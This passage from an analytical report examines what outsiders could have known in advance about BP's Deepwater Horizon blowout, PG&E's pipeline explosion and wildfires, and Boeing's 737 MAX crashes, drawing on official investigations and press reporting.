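The best-known of the nine concerned centralizers, devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. Halliburton's computer model suggested that the well needed more than the six BP had. BP flew 15 more to the rig but did not use them. The manager who won the argument objected mainly that they were the wrong type and might come off and jam in the well, but he also complained that they would take ten hours to install. Another BP engineer rejected a colleague's argument that the hole was straight enough to do without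 the extra centralizers, but thought the manager was right about the balance of risk and reward. The engineer wrote, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine". The Commission could not determine whether the missing centralizers contributed to the blowout, but it was more certain that nobody at BP had weighed all the risks together.

BP changed its plan for sealing the well several times in the two weeks before the blowout, apparently without ever doing a formal risk assessment. One change needed permission from MMS because it put a backup cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, when the normal limit was 1,000 feet. BP applied on April 16, and an official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. Even an outsider who had obtained the application that day would have had only four days before the blowout to understand why it mattered.

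Transocean had its own internal warning in December 2009, when gas entered a well beneath one of its North Sea rigs. The crew had judged a pressure test successful and was replacing heavier fluid with seawater, but closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail", and on April 14, 2010, it sent a milder notice to some North Sea rigs. According to Transocean, neither document reached the Deepwater Horizon.

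### From a refinery to a well

The fines were weak evidence about Macondo, partly because they concerned a different kind of work. At Texas City, BP had neglected old, inherited equipment for years, whereas Macondo was a new well in unfamiliar rock, with dangers that changed from day to day. OSHA's inspectors were not responsible for BP's wells, so their opinion of the company rested on its refineries. The Alaskan leaks were somewhat more relevant because they came from the part of BP that produces oil, but pipeline corrosion has little in common with the unstable cement at Macondo.

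The use of contractors further weakened the connection between BP's earlier safety record and the blowout. BP's engineers designed the well, and two BP representatives on the rig directed the work, but Transocean's crew operated the rig and watched for leaks, and Halliburton designed and tested the cement. The two contractors were partly or wholly responsible for several of the worst mistakes. BP's record at Texas City could not have helped anyone predict that Halliburton would fail to report a bad laboratory test. Both contractors also worked for BP's competitors.

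The way BP made decisions could carry over from its refineries to its offshore drilling. The Chemical Safety Board had faulted BP for cutting refinery budgets without assessing the effect on safety, and the Baker Panel had criticised its directors for weak oversight. At Macondo the Commission found the same habit of changing plans without assessing the risk. An outsider reading the Baker Panel's report in 2007 could have guessed that the habit existed offshore too, but the panel had examined only refineries. There was also some direct evidence from the Gulf, since a former contractor, Kenneth Abbott, had complained about missing engineering documents for BP's Atlantis platform.

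Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one deepwater well in 1,000 has a serious blowout, and that BP's record justified tripling that figure for its own wells. A worker boarding the Deepwater Horizon would then have faced a 0.3% risk of a serious blowout, and would still very likely have come home safely. Across 50 BP wells, the chance of at least one serious blowout would have risen from about 5% to about 14%. The record was therefore more useful to an investor, or to a government deciding how many wells to let BP drill, than to anyone trying to identify the dangerous well.

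### A bad company or a bad industry

The Commission concluded that the industry had failed. It called the root causes "systemic" and warned that without significant reform they "might well recur". It reached this view partly because the contractors served many oil companies and partly because government had left much of the work to the industry's discretion. A 2007 MMS study had identified cementing problems as one of the most significant factors in blowouts between 1992 and 2006. That warning was far more relevant to the accident than any refinery fine, but it applied to every company that drilled.

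Later findings gave this view some support. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) called for better management and safety systems at offshore oil companies, not just BP. Safety+Health's *Safety and environment agency issues violations for Deepwater Horizon oil spill* reported that in October 2011 the offshore regulator's successor cited all three firms for failing to work safely.

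BP's refineries had received far more of OSHA's most severe citations than its competitors' had, which supports the case that BP was an outlier. The strongest finding about the well came from Carl Barbier, the federal judge in the civil case. In 2014 he assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, and found only BP grossly negligent. However, his ruling covered only this accident and did not compare BP with other companies that drilled in the Gulf.

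The Commission's chapter includes some comparison of BP with other companies. Many companies, like BP, put off acoustic checks of their cement until a later stage, and setting a cement plug in seawater was not unusual. But BP could produce no evidence that any company had ever set one so deep in seawater. The chief executives of ExxonMobil and Shell described their companies' safety cultures at the Commission's hearing, and the Commission presented those cultures as examples to follow. That is hard to reconcile with a diagnosis of the whole industry, although chief executives are not neutral witnesses about their own firms.

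The evidence that BP was unusually unsafe is much stronger for its refineries than for its wells. Before April 2010, an outsider had good reason to consider BP the most worrying of the large oil companies, but almost no reason to expect its next disaster to happen offshore.

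## Pacific Gas and Electric before the 2017 and 2018 wildfires

Outsiders had more warning about Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) than about BP. In October 2017, PG&E's power lines started a series of deadly wildfires. By then, a federal jury had convicted the company of crimes connected with a gas explosion, a court-appointed monitor was watching it, consultants had spent a year studying its safety culture for the state, and one of its lines had started a large wildfire in 2015. PG&E serves about 16 million people across 70,000 square miles. The California Public Utilities Commission sets its safety rules and approves its prices, so much of its business passes through public proceedings.

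### The San Bruno explosion

On September 9, 2010, a 54-year-old PG&E gas pipeline burst under a residential street in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. In June 2011 an expert panel set up by the California Public Utilities Commission criticised PG&E for having too many layers of management and putting too much emphasis on financial performance. The panel described a culture "whose rhetoric does not match its practices", as recounted in NorthStar Consulting Group's *Assessment of Pacific Gas and Electric Corporation and Pacific Gas and Electric* (2017). Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board called the explosion an "organizational accident", meaning that the specific violations resulted from a deeper failure in how PG&E worked.

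Years later, in April 2015, the California Public Utilities Commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E. In August 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of violating a pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. The court put PG&E under a monitor for five years from January 2017, according to the commission's *Modified Safety Policy Division Staff Report for Investigation (I.)15-08-019* (2023).

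In August 2015, between the penalty and the conviction, the commission opened an inquiry into whether PG&E's culture and governance put safety first. The commission asked why "the traditional tools of enforcement" were not preventing accidents, which came close to a public admission that its fines had not worked.

The 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno was weak evidence about PG&E's wildfire risk, because buried pipes and overhead wires fail for different reasons. It was better evidence about how well PG&E inspected its equipment and kept its records, which mattered for the safety of both pipelines and power lines.

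### How power lines start fires

PG&E's local lines carry 12,000 volts, mostly through bare wires. If a tree falls on a wire, the wire can snap and land in dry grass while still live. A branch that only touches a wire can drop sparks and molten metal on the ground. Strong wind can slap two wires together or break a pole, and then spread the fire that results. Joseph Mitchell, a physicist who campaigned for stricter rules, found that electrical equipment started no more than 10% of California's fires but 40% of its worst ones.

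The main defence is to keep trees away from the wires. PG&E's contractors patrolled every overhead line once a year, looking for trees that could grow or fall into it before the next visit. They marked those trees, and other crews trimmed or removed them.

Separate inspections covered the equipment. For local lines, the state required a quick visual patrol every year in towns and every two years in rural areas, with a detailed inspection at least every five years. The state let each company set its own schedule for high-voltage transmission lines. PG&E's rule was to inspect most steel towers in detail every five years, usually from the ground.

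When a line fails, fuses and circuit breakers should cut the current. Many lines also have reclosers, devices that cut the power and then try to restore it automatically. This prevents a long blackout when a branch has only brushed the wire, but if the wire is on the ground, each attempt to restore power can start a fire. In dry weather, a utility can turn off the automatic restart and send a crew to check the line instead. In extreme winds, it can also shut off a line before it fails.

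### The Butte Fire

In September 2015, two weeks after the safety culture inquiry opened, a wind-driven fire burned about 70,000 acres in Amador and Calaveras counties and killed two people. Cal Fire, the state fire agency, concluded in 2016 that PG&E equipment sparked the fire after a pine leaned into a power line. In April 2017 the commission issued PG&E two citations over the fire, totalling $8.3 million.

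The Butte Fire was probably the most useful warning in PG&E's record. Officials had published its cause more than a year before October 2017, and the same kind of failure would recur, a tree touching a live wire in dry, windy weather. The problem was not unique to PG&E, since power lines had reportedly started several of the fires that burned southern California in October 2007. But PG&E had spent years telling its regulator that northern California was different, and the Butte Fire was good evidence that power lines could start such fires there too.

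### The argument over fire-safety rules

After the 2007 fires, the commission opened a proceeding in late 2008 to write new rules for utilities. *Deflect, Delay, Defer* (Worth, Pinchin and Sullivan, 2020), an investigation for the public television series FRONTLINE, reviewed hundreds of the documents filed with the commission and found dozens of instances in which PG&E had resisted new rules.

Utilities had to report only fires larger than 100 acres, but Mitchell wanted them to report every fire their equipment started, so that they could find trouble spots while the fires were still small. The reports would have given the regulator a leading indicator of the kind outsiders lacked at Texas City. PG&E replied that an earlier attempt had been "a waste of commission staff and utility time" and that disclosing its role in fires could expose it to lawsuits. The commission rejected Mitchell's proposal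 in 2012 and did not require the reports until 2014.

PG&E also opposed a requirement to plan for extreme winds. It argued that such a plan would duplicate existing ones, and that strong winds in northern California came mostly with winter storms, outside the fire season. In 2012 the commission ordered the two large southern utilities to write such plans and asked PG&E to judge in good faith whether it needed one. PG&E decided it did not and filed a six-page summary of its existing measures, which the commission accepted in 2013 over the objections of Mitchell's group.

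PG&E accepted the idea of statewide fire-danger maps but fought over the details, including who would pay. The commission adopted the maps in January 2018, three months after the October 2017 fires.

When asked about this history in 2020, a PG&E spokeswoman pointed out that the commission's 2012 decision had called southern California "the area of the state with the greatest risk". That is a fair defence of PG&E's position in 2012 but a poor one of its position in 2016, when it still described its fire threat as "very different from conditions in Southern California" after Cal Fire had traced the Butte Fire to the company's equipment. The spokeswoman also called the fire reports that PG&E had opposed "an invaluable tool".

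At a state senate hearing in 2015, the southern utilities described their policies for reclosers, which automatically restart power lines. A PG&E executive said that his company's policy was "very similar", which would have reassured an outsider. The commission's investigators later listed three written PG&E policies in force in October 2017, including one for disabling reclosers when fire danger was very high, so Worth and colleagues went too far in concluding that PG&E had no formal policy. But Southern California Edison had disabled its reclosers throughout the fire season since at least 1956, while PG&E adopted a system-wide policy only in June 2018, after a senator had written a bill requiring one.

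In this proceeding, unlike in the BP cases, the public could compare how firms responded to the same proposals. Edison usually sided with PG&E. San Diego Gas & Electric, whose equipment had started major fires in 2003 and 2007, was the most willing to accept new rules. Mark Ferron, a commissioner from 2011 to 2014, rated PG&E nine out of ten for obstruction. He gave that rating after the disasters, when it was easy to be harsh, so the filings are better evidence. They were public all along, but few people outside the proceeding had reason to read them.

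### The NorthStar report

NorthStar Consulting Group, the management consultancy chosen for the safety culture inquiry, delivered its assessment on May 8, 2017, five months before that year's fires. Its staff had worked at PG&E from May to December 2016, where they conducted more than 250 interviews, reviewed answers to nearly 900 information requests, and sat in on meetings of executives and board committees.

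They found people at every level committed to safety, and a company willing to hear criticism. But PG&E's efforts since San Bruno had been "somewhat reactionary", with many separate initiatives and no overall plan. The company had moved quickly to fix its gas system and more slowly to change its culture. The divisions running gas and power generation had made more progress than the one running the power lines. Managers in the head office had changed more than crews, for whom it was still "business as usual" in many respects.

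PG&E's corporate safety department had been low in the organisation, inside a unit that reported to the gas business, and until March 2017 the officer in charge had no significant background in safety or operations. Surveys in 2012 and 2014 had shown that employees needed more encouragement to raise concerns, but PG&E did not start a campaign to encourage them until the autumn of 2016. Safety training for crew foremen would not finish until 2019.

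One finding was that PG&E did not separate safety from reliability when it planned its spending. The two often go together, but leaving a power line on in dry, high winds keeps service reliable and may be dangerous.

None of NorthStar's nine main conclusions mentioned trees or wildfire. The consultants recommended a company-wide safety plan but thought tree clearance should stay with the division responsible for it. A careful reader in May 2017 would have learned that PG&E's electric business lagged behind its gas business on safety. That reader would also have had to consider the Butte Fire and the weather to conclude that PG&E's lines might cause a catastrophe that autumn.

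### The fires of October 2017

The last and most specific warning was about the weather. On October 7, 2017, the National Weather Service issued a Red Flag Warning, its alert for conditions in which fires spread quickly, for much of northern California. PG&E rated the fire danger "Extreme" on October 8 and 9. San Diego Gas & Electric had been shutting off lines in such conditions since 2013, but PG&E had no procedure for doing so. Fires broke out on the evening of October 8, and 44 people died.

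The California Public Utilities Commission investigated 17 fires that involved PG&E equipment. Its *Report on October 2017 Fire Siege* (2019) gives findings on 15 of them and omits two for which information was still confidential. Half of the 44 deaths were in the Tubbs Fire, and on the state's evidence these should not count against PG&E. Cal Fire ruled out every cause except an electrical fault in privately owned equipment, although it could not identify the event that set off the fire. The commission found no PG&E violations there. The other 22 people died in fires that began at PG&E's lines.

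In 12 of the 15 fires, a tree or branch hit a line. In six of these, investigators concluded that an arborist or forester could reasonably have identified the dangerous tree beforehand. PG&E's inspectors had passed the same trees year after year. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Settlement Agreement Between Pacific Gas and Electric Company*, signed in December 2019, the parties agreed that in the previous five years the inspectors had marked only one of the trees behind the tree-related violations for work. Crews had trimmed that tree twice.

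PG&E had argued that a routine visual inspection could not detect decay inside a trunk. In response, the commission's investigators cited a 1996 study in which arborists, tree surgeons and foresters estimated the decay in laurel oaks by eye and were, on average, very close. The study is weak evidence of how well inspectors can judge trees along thousands of miles of line, because it covered only ten trees, all of one species and all known to be hazardous. The investigators also accepted that some decay has no outward sign, as in the La Porte Fire, where they found no violation.

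Their evidence about the inspectors was stronger. PG&E did not require new tree inspectors to have a forestry degree or an arborist's certificate, and it set no deadline for getting the certificate. In December 2018 it was still trying to establish the qualifications of 43 of the 104 inspectors on its list.

The violations did not correspond closely to the deaths. The deadliest fire at PG&E's lines, which killed nine people in Mendocino County, began when oak branches fell on two lines. The violations there were for missing records and an unreported second ignition site, and none was for overlooking a dangerous tree. The record-keeping and reporting failures did not start the fire, though they may suggest wider disorder.

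In 2022, consultants also concluded that fuses and other protective equipment had sometimes failed to cut the current in 2017, leaving live wires on dry vegetation for far longer than industry standards allow. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution SPD-19* (2023), the penalties for the 2017 and 2018 fires were about $2.137 billion. PG&E disputed some of the violations and neither contested nor admitted others.

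### The Camp Fire

At 6:15 a.m. on November 8, 2018, PG&E's control centre recorded an interruption on the Caribou-Palermo line, a high-voltage transmission line in the mountains of Butte County. A few minutes later, a PG&E employee driving along the canyon saw a fire beneath a transmission tower and, having no phone signal, reported it by radio. The fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020). The District Attorney attributed 84 deaths directly to the fire, one fewer than the commonly cited 85.

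Before the fire, anyone could have learned that the line was nearly a century old and ran through country that burned easily. Age alone is weak evidence of danger, because a well-maintained old line can be safe.

After the Camp Fire in November 2018, The Wall Street Journal used a freedom of information request to get Forest Service records about work needed on a PG&E line that crossed the agency's land. Federal documents showed that PG&E had delayed maintenance on several lines in the areas of northern California with the highest fire danger. Some records of PG&E's dealings with the Forest Service over this work dated from 2017 and early 2018. A reporter or local official could have requested them before the fire if they had known that the Forest Service had them.

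The fire started when a worn metal hook that held up the line broke. The wear was visible only to people who looked closely at the tower. The prosecutor concluded that it should have been visible for at least 50 years, and that scores of PG&E employees had been in a position to see it, but none had ever recorded it. One division maintained the towers and another the wires, and each assumed that the other was responsible for the hooks, which the prosecutor called "orphan equipment". Long (2020) quotes his findings in *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification*, a filing in which a consumer group's lawyer argued that the state should not certify PG&E as safe. A television investigation, ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had ‘severe wear’*, reported that the company knew about the wear months before the fire, but this evidence was also internal to the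 company.

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. It had not admitted wrongdoing in its settlement over the 2017 fires. The fire charge required recklessness, which legally means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. The prosecutor saw the same faults in inspection and record keeping that had led to the San Bruno convictions, and blamed a culture of "elevating profits over safety".

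The Camp Fire would have been hard to predict from the October 2017 fires. Those had mostly involved trees and local lines, whereas the Camp Fire began with a metal part on a transmission tower. PG&E's precautions also focused on local lines. In October 2018 it carried out its first large shutoff for fire safety, cutting power to 60,000 customers, but its policy did not extend to high-voltage transmission lines because it thought that shutting them down would be too complex and might destabilise the grid.

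### Why the warnings did not prevent the fires

The California Public Utilities Commission was responsible for much of the delay. From 2008 to 2018 it had no wildfire prevention specialist on staff, although it was writing the rules on wildfires. Mike Florio, a former commissioner who oversaw the proceeding from 2011, told Worth and colleagues that "you don't get a focus on something until it becomes a problem". On November 29, 2018, the regulator ordered PG&E to carry out the safety recommendations in NorthStar's report, according to the commission's *PG&E Safety Culture Investigation*. That was almost 19 months after the report and three weeks after the Camp Fire began. An earlier order might have made PG&E better run, but the company would probably still not have found the hook or the rotten oaks, because the recommendations were mostly about management, training and communication.

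PG&E also tended to reform whichever part of the company had just failed. It reformed its gas operations after San Bruno and its wildfire safety work after the Camp Fire. By November 2021, the federal monitor was warning PG&E not to cut its gas safety teams to pay for the wildfire work. San Diego Gas & Electric likewise changed its practices after its own equipment started fires. Its success shows that the measures were practical years before 2017, but not that PG&E could have adopted them as quickly, because PG&E's system is larger and more complex.

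William Alsup, the federal judge supervising PG&E's probation, wrote in April 2020 that the company had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions. Financial gain may explain the worn equipment better than it explains the fight over rules, since PG&E could often have recovered the cost of improvements from its customers. Fear of lawsuits and dislike of outside control, both evident in its filings, probably mattered as well.

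Outsiders' information was also too general to direct a crew to a particular tree. PG&E's inspectors recorded a tree's height or diameter only if they marked it for work, so there was almost no record of the trees they wrongly passed as safe, and even someone with full access to the files could not have identified them. Preventing the fires would have required sending better-trained inspectors along every line in high-risk areas, or turning the power off when the wind rose.

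In October 2019, PG&E cut power to more than a million customers during windstorms. Nobody died that year in a fire started by its equipment, and the company reported finding hundreds of places where the shutoffs had probably prevented a fire. But one of its transmission lines started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. Customers and officials were angry about the blackouts, and angrier when PG&E's chief executive said it would probably take at least ten years to make them unnecessary.

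## Boeing before and between the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had carried passengers for only 17 months when the first one crashed, whereas Pacific Gas and Electric's failures had accumulated in public for seven years before its worst fires. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The fault lay in software that most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Before the first crash, outsiders could see weaknesses in how Boeing and its regulator worked but almost nothing of the danger itself, most of which became public between the two crashes.

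### How MCAS worked

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. For the MAX, Boeing chose larger engines that burn less fuel, and had to mount them further forward and higher up to keep them clear of the runway. In the new position, the engines made the nose tend to rise further than on the previous model when it was already high, which brought the aircraft closer to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift.

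Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has a vane on each side of the fuselage to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one of them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

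If that vane gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots could raise the nose with thumb switches, but doing so reset the software, which pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. The Lion Air aircraft's two vanes already disagreed by about 20 degrees during taxiing, so a simple comparison before take-off would have exposed the fault.

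Boeing had also understated the software's power. Its original safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, said each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a possible five or so. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised that figure to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed. Two activations could then push the stabiliser to the end of its range if the pilots did not correct them. FAA engineers told the Seattle Times that they had known only the lower figure. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* (2020) reproduces the newspaper's investigation.

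Boeing relied on one vane partly because of how it rated the consequences of a failure. It classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might hurt people but not kill them. Engineers usually allow such a system to depend on a single sensor. Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous" in a steep, banked descent, and that rating normally calls for at least two sensors. Both ratings assumed that pilots would respond quickly, and federal guidance allowed them four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

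### Why Boeing did not tell pilots

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training. In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

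In June 2013, Boeing employees noted in meeting minutes that emphasising MCAS as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. On March 30, 2016, hours after two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the flight manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA later approved training that pilots could finish on a computer in about two hours.

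Boeing said in its defence that MCAS would activate only in extreme conditions, and that pilots already had a checklist for a "runaway" stabiliser, which told them to cut its electrical power. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft, and the crew cut the power after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to use the cut-out switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

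The defence leaves out how different the two problems look from the cockpit. A runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped when the pilots intervened, and then started again. Pulling back on the control column normally stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but MCAS disabled that function.

### What outsiders could see before October 2018

The commercial pressure behind the 737 MAX was public from the beginning. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, promising fuel savings of up to 15%. In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to do the same with the 737. In July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. In August, Boeing launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines.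 An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

Boeing's haste was a weak warning, because Airbus had also put new engines on an old design and its aircraft did not crash in the same way. Critics who blame a change of priorities at Boeing after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas make a larger claim that needs its own evidence.

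In July 2014, Boeing announced in a press release that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX, but the FAA did not decide the matter until August 2016. Boeing had promised its customers a decision that belonged to its regulator. Anyone who noticed this could have asked what Boeing would do if a new feature made more training necessary. Boeing later played down such a feature.

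The production line was also under visible strain. Boeing increased 737 output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month in 2018 and planned to reach 57 the following year. By September, newspapers were reporting that Boeing had brought back retired workers. These were signs of possible assembly mistakes, but the MCAS flaw was in the design, so even an aircraft built exactly to specification would have it.

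The closest match to the MCAS failure was the battery of the 787, Boeing's previous new airliner. In January 2013 the lithium batteries on two 787s failed, and regulators grounded the plane worldwide for more than three months. The FAA had not grounded an entire airliner fleet since 1979. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery failure, and that the FAA's reviewers had missed the omission. MCAS later passed FAA review in much the same way. A reader of the board's report had good reason to doubt the next safety assessment Boeing sent to the FAA, although Boeing had since enclosed the battery in a metal box and nobody had died.

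The settlement that Boeing and the FAA announced in December 2015 was weaker evidence about MCAS than it appeared. It resolved 13 investigations, and Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The cases involved tools left inside aircraft, millions of misshapen fasteners and subcontractors' falsified records. They showed that Boeing was slow to correct known problems in its factories but had little to do with flight software.

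There were also strong reasons for confidence. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. In August 2018 the FAA published a fact sheet highlighting a 95% fall in the fatality rate over two decades. By the time the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, 83 customers had ordered more than 3,600 of the planes.

### Boeing employees who certified for the FAA

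The FAA has delegated some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years because they know the products best. Under a programme it set up in 2005, it gave Boeing and other companies more of this work and more control over the employees who did it. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", who judged on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met the rules. For the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for some 1,500 representatives.

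Auditors had publicly criticised this arrangement. In November 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement role. In April 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported union concerns that the FAA had too few inspectors and engineers to supervise the representatives it already had. That October the inspector general found that the FAA had no sound way to decide how many staff it needed, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors instead of threats to critical systems.

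In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff and other public employees sent the agency a report on its plans to delegate more certification work to manufacturers. They wrote that it was contrary to human nature to expect a company with a large financial stake to always judge its own designs correctly, and that later audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature. An outsider might have been able to get a copy from the unions.

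These warnings accurately described how MCAS got past the FAA, but they applied to the whole American industry. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The House committee's staff examined the programme only at Boeing, so their findings cannot show that it worked worse there than elsewhere. The figures for the MAX, which might have alarmed people more, did not become public until June 2020.

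The representatives also understood the danger better than the FAA did. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning a fault in one angle-of-attack vane. In 2016 another raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight. Neither concern led to an adequate change in the design, and the committee found no sign that the representatives told the FAA. Delegation had given the work to people with the right knowledge, but they reported to Boeing's managers.

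Under that arrangement, a representative who held out could be removed. The Seattle Times reported in May 2019 that a senior engineer had insisted in 2016 on stricter tests of the MAX's engine fire-suppression system, and that Boeing removed him from the programme less than a month after his colleagues backed him. Boeing replied that it had procedures to protect the representatives' independence. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Bend Bulletin as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, found that the FAA had handed Boeing nearly complete control and that staff turnover had left two relatively inexperienced engineers overseeing Boeing's work.

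### Between the crashes

Stronger evidence became public within days of the Lion Air crash. On November 6, 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about unwanted nose-down movement caused by a faulty angle-of-attack reading. On November 7, the FAA published an emergency directive, a legally binding order to operators. The directive warned that a false reading from one sensor could make a MAX repeatedly push its own nose down and possibly hit the ground.

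Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft of its directive. After airlines asked about the system, Boeing described it in a message to them on November 10. By November 13 the Wall Street Journal and other newspapers had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about it. Pilots' union officials at American and Southwest criticised the omission. A spokesman for American's pilots said that his training for the MAX had consisted of little more than an hour on an iPad.

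At the end of November, Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report with flight recorder data showing that the two vanes had disagreed and that the pilots had repeatedly struggled to keep the nose up. By December, an outsider could know what had gone wrong, that it could happen to any MAX with a faulty vane, and that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. This was a better public warning than any available before the other disasters, because it concerned the exact failure that followed and no other airliner had MCAS.

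The evidence did not show whether pilots who now knew about the problem could handle it. Boeing and the FAA thought they could, and the crew that flew the plane the day before the crash had done so without being told about MCAS. Lion Air was also easy to blame. Its ten earlier accidents had killed 25 people in total, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. A mechanic had fitted the faulty vane the day before the crash.

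A rough calculation shows how unlikely the first crash would have been if the 737 MAX were as safe as an established airliner. Suppose 200 of the aircraft had each made five flights a day for six months, about 180,000 flights, and that an established airliner has one fatal crash in every five million flights. The chance of a crash so early would then be about 4%. The crash could have been bad luck, especially at an airline with a poor record, but a probability that low should have worried people even before they had heard of MCAS.

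The most detailed public account appeared in the Seattle Times on March 17, 2019, about a week after the Ethiopian crash. Engineers had told the reporter, Dominic Gates, about flaws in Boeing's safety analysis. It understated how far MCAS could move the plane's tail, didn't account for the system resetting after a pilot responded, and allowed it to rely on a single sensor. Gates had sent these details to Boeing and the FAA for comment about four days before the crash. The FAA replied that it had followed its standard process. Boeing said that the story contained "some significant mischaracterizations" and that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS. The House committee later found that key FAA officials had not known about the redesign.

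On March 11, the day after the second crash, Boeing outlined a software change it had been developing since soon after the first. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13. The FAA had justified its earlier inaction by saying it lacked the data to support a grounding. Investors also seem to have been unconcerned before the second crash, since Boeing's share price was higher on March 1 than before the first.

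### What stayed internal

In December 2018, FAA analysts calculated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. Even over 45 years of flying, that would be one crash every three years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, which made sense only if Boeing finished the fix before another faulty vane triggered MCAS. The public saw the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

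The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when the readings from its two vanes disagreed, but in August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

The employee messages that Congress published in January 2020 are the most quoted of the internal records. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of mandatory simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." That December, describing how he had talked airlines out of it, he wrote, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." These messages are direct evidence that cost pressure shaped the training. The countdown clock in the MAX managers' conference room, which one of the managers called an "excitement generator", is weaker evidence because many projects with no safety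 problem have something similar. Boeing's decision in 2012 to cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics is better evidence of what the company gave up to meet its schedule.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey would have supported the auditors' concerns about delegation, but nobody outside Boeing saw it until a whistleblower gave it to the committee.

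In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme. He described exhausting schedules and falling quality, and said that for the first time he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson suggested halting production, as the military would. According to Pierson, the executive replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Lion Air flight 610 crashed three months later.

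Pierson's letter warned about workmanship, but investigators traced the crashes mainly to the design of MCAS and the assumptions behind it. The letter therefore did not predict the crash, though the timing makes it look as if it did. If it had become public in June 2018, it would have been good evidence of danger at Boeing, but it would have done little to help anyone identify the cause.

### The House report and Boeing's reply

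The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings on September 16, 2020, after an 18-month investigation in which it obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of documents. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises the findings under five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing's representatives, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers.

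The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and phrases such as "grossly insufficient oversight" reflect their judgement. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes and from interviews with its managers. The programme's chief engineer, for example, admitted that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know it used one vane or could activate repeatedly.

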